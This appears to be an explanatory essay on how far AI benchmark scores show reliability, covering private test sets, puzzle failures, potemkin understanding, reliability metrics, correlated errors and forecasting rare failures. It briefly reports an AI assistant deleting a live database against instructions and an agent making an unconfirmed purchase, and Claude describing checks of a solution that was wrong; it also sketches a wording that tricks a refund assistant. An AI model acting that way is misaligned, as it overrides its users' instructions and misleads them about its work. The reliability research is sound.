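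Keeping questions private slows this down. The 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 are split into public, semi-private and fully private sets, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In an earlier test, of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, ARC Prize used 400 public tasks and 100 semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that the semi-private tasks were used to assess overfitting, which means doing well on familiar questions without learning the general skill.

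Test questions are rarely completely private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's computers. The tester has to trust the developer not to keep them for training, unless the model can be downloaded and run offline.

A higher score on public tasks than on private ones does not prove overfitting. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public ARC-AGI-3 games than on the semi-private ones. The model may have benefited from the public games being available, or those games may be easier. Testing people on both sets would help distinguish these explanations.

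Outsiders can't check private entries, which is a serious drawback. Independent auditors found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. With a private catalogue, readers have to trust that its owner wrote clear questions, marked them correctly and chose them fairly. Users also can't learn from it which requests to avoid.

A mixed catalogue avoids some of these problems. The owner can publish enough questions for outsiders to judge their quality and keep similar ones private, as Humanity's Last Exam did. When the owner replaces private questions, it can publish the old ones so that auditors eventually see them.

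The comparison needs many pairs of public questions and private variants. Leading models can fail a new question and pass close variants of it, as they did in Humanity's First Exam. So a model that passes a famous question and fails its private variant may have memorized the famous one, or it may just have made an isolated error on the variant. If a model released after the public questions did consistently better on them than on their variants across dozens of pairs, that would be much stronger evidence of memorization.

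## What do these failures imply about how far a model can be relied on?

Failures on easy questions are good evidence that a model's average score is not enough to decide how far to rely on it. Users also need to know whether the same inputs fail every time, how many steps a task takes and who chooses the inputs. These failures are weak evidence about whether the model understands anything.

People who study these failures draw three different conclusions from them:

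| Conclusion | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models lack general understanding | Developers will fix each known failure, but models will keep failing new tasks that are just as easy |
| The puzzles are unrepresentative | Failures are rare in ordinary use and will become rarer as models improve |
| Reliability is separate from ability | Two equally accurate models can differ in how dependably they succeed, and accuracy can rise without dependability |

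These predictions can all be partly true.

### The case that models lack understanding

Kaj Sotala's post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) describes several tasks that leading models of the time failed. One was a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output described several checks of its solution, but the solution included an illegal move and a piece that vanished from the diagram. GPT-4.5 produced a 30-move solution and labelled it the shortest, but the shortest takes 15 moves.

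Before giving Claude the actual puzzle, Sotala asked it how to solve such puzzles in general, and it named a suitable algorithm. When it then received the puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. Claude had the necessary knowledge but did not use it without the earlier question.

Sotala argues that these models' existing training should have been enough for such simple tasks. Since it wasn't, they probably generalize poorly and would struggle with anything truly new. Developers could easily train a model to do each task, so Sotala would not count later success on the same tasks as evidence against the argument.

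Newer models soon solved the sliding puzzle. Readers replied that people are bad at applying what they learn to new situations, and that many earlier predictions about the limits of language models had failed within months. Sotala kept the main argument but lowered the estimated chance that reasoning models would leave the problem unsolved, from 70% to at most 30%.

The post also predicted that models would keep improving where programs can check the answers, such as in mathematics, but would produce few new results. The prediction about new results was wrong for mathematics, where models have since proved major theorems. It is still unclear whether they generalize well elsewhere. New easy questions are a fairer test than Sotala's original ones, and most newer models failed the new questions in Humanity's First Exam much less often than their predecessors did.

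The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, focuses more on what we can infer from a test result. A person who is good at one skill is usually good at similar ones, so we can test a few skills in an exam and infer the rest. Mitchell argues that we can't make the same inference for AI. Exams for people also assume that the candidate hasn't memorized large parts of the internet.

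A model can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell's essay describes a 2018 paper about a neural network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions in its training data often included a ruler. Another example in the essay, Apple's problem about small kiwis, is less convincing now that a rerun has found that many remarks like the one about the kiwis' size are ambiguous. The argument about inference does not depend on that example, however.

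### When is a human exam valid for a model?

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this argument into a definition. Their example is the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the likely misunderstandings.

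The formal version has four parts:

- An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*.
- F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that models might have.
- A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no one with a human misunderstanding could answer entirely correctly. If f belongs to F_h and matches f* on the whole keystone, then f = f*.
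- A model has potemkin understanding if it matches f* on a keystone but differs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Keystone questions are a valid test of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If a model can state the haiku rule but then writes lines of random length, stating the rule doesn't prove that it understands haiku. The model's score on keystone questions still predicts its score on similar questions, but not how well it will use the same knowledge in other tasks.

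To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
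| Edit something to make it fit or not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The paper doubles the error rate for the first task because a model that guessed would be right half the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, halves the rates for all three tasks to undo this, which understates the error rates for the last two.

The researchers also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then had them judge in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme, and then recognized that the words did not rhyme.

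An automated test gave a higher figure. Each model wrote five new questions related to an exam question it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since the model must have made a mistake in either the answer or the grade. But some of those mistakes may be arithmetic slips rather than misunderstandings.

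The most serious objection is that the study has no human baseline. According to the LessWrong critique, students also memorize definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. The researchers anticipated part of this objection and also required models to judge several examples correctly, but this only modestly increased how many then answered all ten further questions correctly. Answering all ten is a strict standard, because even a model that is right 95% of the time would often miss at least one.

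The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, but a related problem appears in newer work. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. Sometimes the reasoning model filled in the missing part of the definition, and sometimes it identified a problem but accepted the definition anyway. Some of the changes were so subtle that people would probably miss them too.

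Other evidence suggests that models and people can misunderstand in similar ways. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led to similar errors in people and in 46 open models. If the errors were similar in most subjects, exams written for people would be better tests of models than the potemkin results imply.

### Do puzzle failures matter in ordinary work?

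There is a good case for not worrying much when models fail puzzles. People collected many of these puzzles because models failed them, so the failure rate is a poor estimate of how often models make errors in ordinary use. Humans fail some of them too. It is also hard to believe that models capable of proving major theorems are generally bad at reasoning.

However, the theorems are stronger evidence of ability than of reliability, because proof-checking software can discard failed attempts, and most requests for advice have no such check.

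There is very little evidence on whether a model's score on trick questions predicts its failures in real work. Mitchell argues that benchmarks in general predict real-world success poorly, but does not examine trick questions separately. A reader of Sotala's post claimed, without giving data, that mistakes on a set of carefully checked easy problems correlate very well with performance on real tasks. A convincing study would compare many models' trick-question scores with their error rates in recorded work, and would control for general ability, since stronger models probably do better at both.

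Reports of accidents do not show how far a model can be relied on either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses three. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The paper matches each accident to a test that could have given warning, such as checking whether the assistant still obeyed a reworded version of the rule about the database. The matches are plausible, but the researchers made them after the accidents, so they do not show that the tests would have picked out these systems in advance.

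### Measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four parts:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when the wording or data format changes, or when a tool fails.
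- Predictability is whether the model's confidence indicates when it will succeed.
- Safety is how often the model breaks rules and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that use tools to carry out tasks. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The other was the airline part of the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because the other 24 contained errors. The researchers ran each task five times, then tried five rewordings of the instructions and introduced tool faults.

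Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool faults well, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models estimated their average success rate more accurately. On GAIA, though, they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, which a user needs to know when deciding which answers to check.

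The measure of consistency needs careful reading. For a task with success rate p, it is (2p − 1)², which gives these scores for five runs:

| Successful runs out of five | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. If it improves from no successes to four, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the improved version. Slow progress on this measure may partly mean that models have begun to solve tasks they used to fail every time. The overall reliability score also leaves out safety, which improved noticeably. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic.

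Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is close to perfect, and agents are still far from that on realistic tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra is now close to perfect accuracy on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, and it was almost as accurate over four runs as over one. The Princeton tests did not include Astra, so we don't know whether it is equally consistent as an agent.

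A model needs to be more reliable when no one checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can be useful to someone who reviews its output, but may be unacceptable if it issues refunds or edits databases unsupervised.

### Steps, trials and votes

Small error rates add up over any long task, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, it will complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). To succeed 95% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right. A checker that caught and repaired nine out of ten errors would raise a 99% agent to that level.

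This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in certain tasks, more than 61% of tasks will succeed, but retrying the failed ones may not help.

When a model passes all of n trials and n is large, the upper limit on the failure rate calculated in the previous section is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Getting the limit down to one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to inputs like those in the test.

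Running a model several times and taking the majority answer can remove random errors, but not errors that the model makes every time. The table shows the effect on yes-or-no questions for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Type of error | One run | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 10% | 0.9% |
| Half random, half on questions it always fails | 10% | 5.1% |
| All on questions it always fails | 10% | 10% |

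In the first row, the probability that a majority of the five runs (at least three) are wrong is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.86%. The last row is closer to GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam.

### When someone can choose the input

A model's average test score describes how well it performs when the mix of inputs resembles the test's. The score can be badly misleading when someone can deliberately choose inputs the model fails on.

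Suppose a shop's AI assistant handles 99.9% of refund requests correctly, and the other 0.1% use a particular wording that always makes it approve an invalid claim. If someone posts that wording online, everyone who copies it will get a refund, even though the assistant would still score 99.9% on the original test. The shop therefore needs to know the highest failure rate on any input that somebody could find, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

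Using many copies of the same model makes the problem worse. The copies have the same parameters, so a wording that fools one every time will fool the others too, unless the businesses using them have added different instructions or checks. With human clerks, a trick that fools one may not fool the next.

Models from different companies also share many errors, as they did in Humanity's First Exam. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Two closely related models in Meta's Llama family matched 97% of the time. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, even when they came from different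 companies.

Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and people tend to choose it too. Faulty answer keys would also inflate the figure, since two models that both give the true answer would count as making the same mistake.

The same study simulated the effect on hiring. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some overlap is desirable, because unsuitable applicants should rank low everywhere, but an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks low is also likely to rank low with the others.

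*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This is weaker evidence of a shared defect than it appears, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even excellent forecasters would have strongly correlated errors.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test with a thousand queries will probably miss a failure that affects one query in 100,000, but a popular model could produce that failure many times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from a small test. The method works because a query that didn't cause a failure when tested can still have a small chance of causing one.

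The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. The researchers call this the elicitation probability.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, then convert the score back to a probability. This estimates p for the worst of n queries.

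The line is approximately straight because the extreme values of many random quantities follow a common statistical pattern. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Extending a line through just these two points, for simplicity, gives:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
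| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their settings. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72%.

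The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors could be small in absolute terms. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling full responses would have taken much more compute. In a smaller test with full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

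Risk can also be high when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The researchers also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The same method could be used to forecast wrong answers to ordinary questions. But it assumes that later queries will be like those in the test, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. People who search for trick questions do this, so a forecast based on ordinary queries could greatly underestimate how often the model will fail on their questions.
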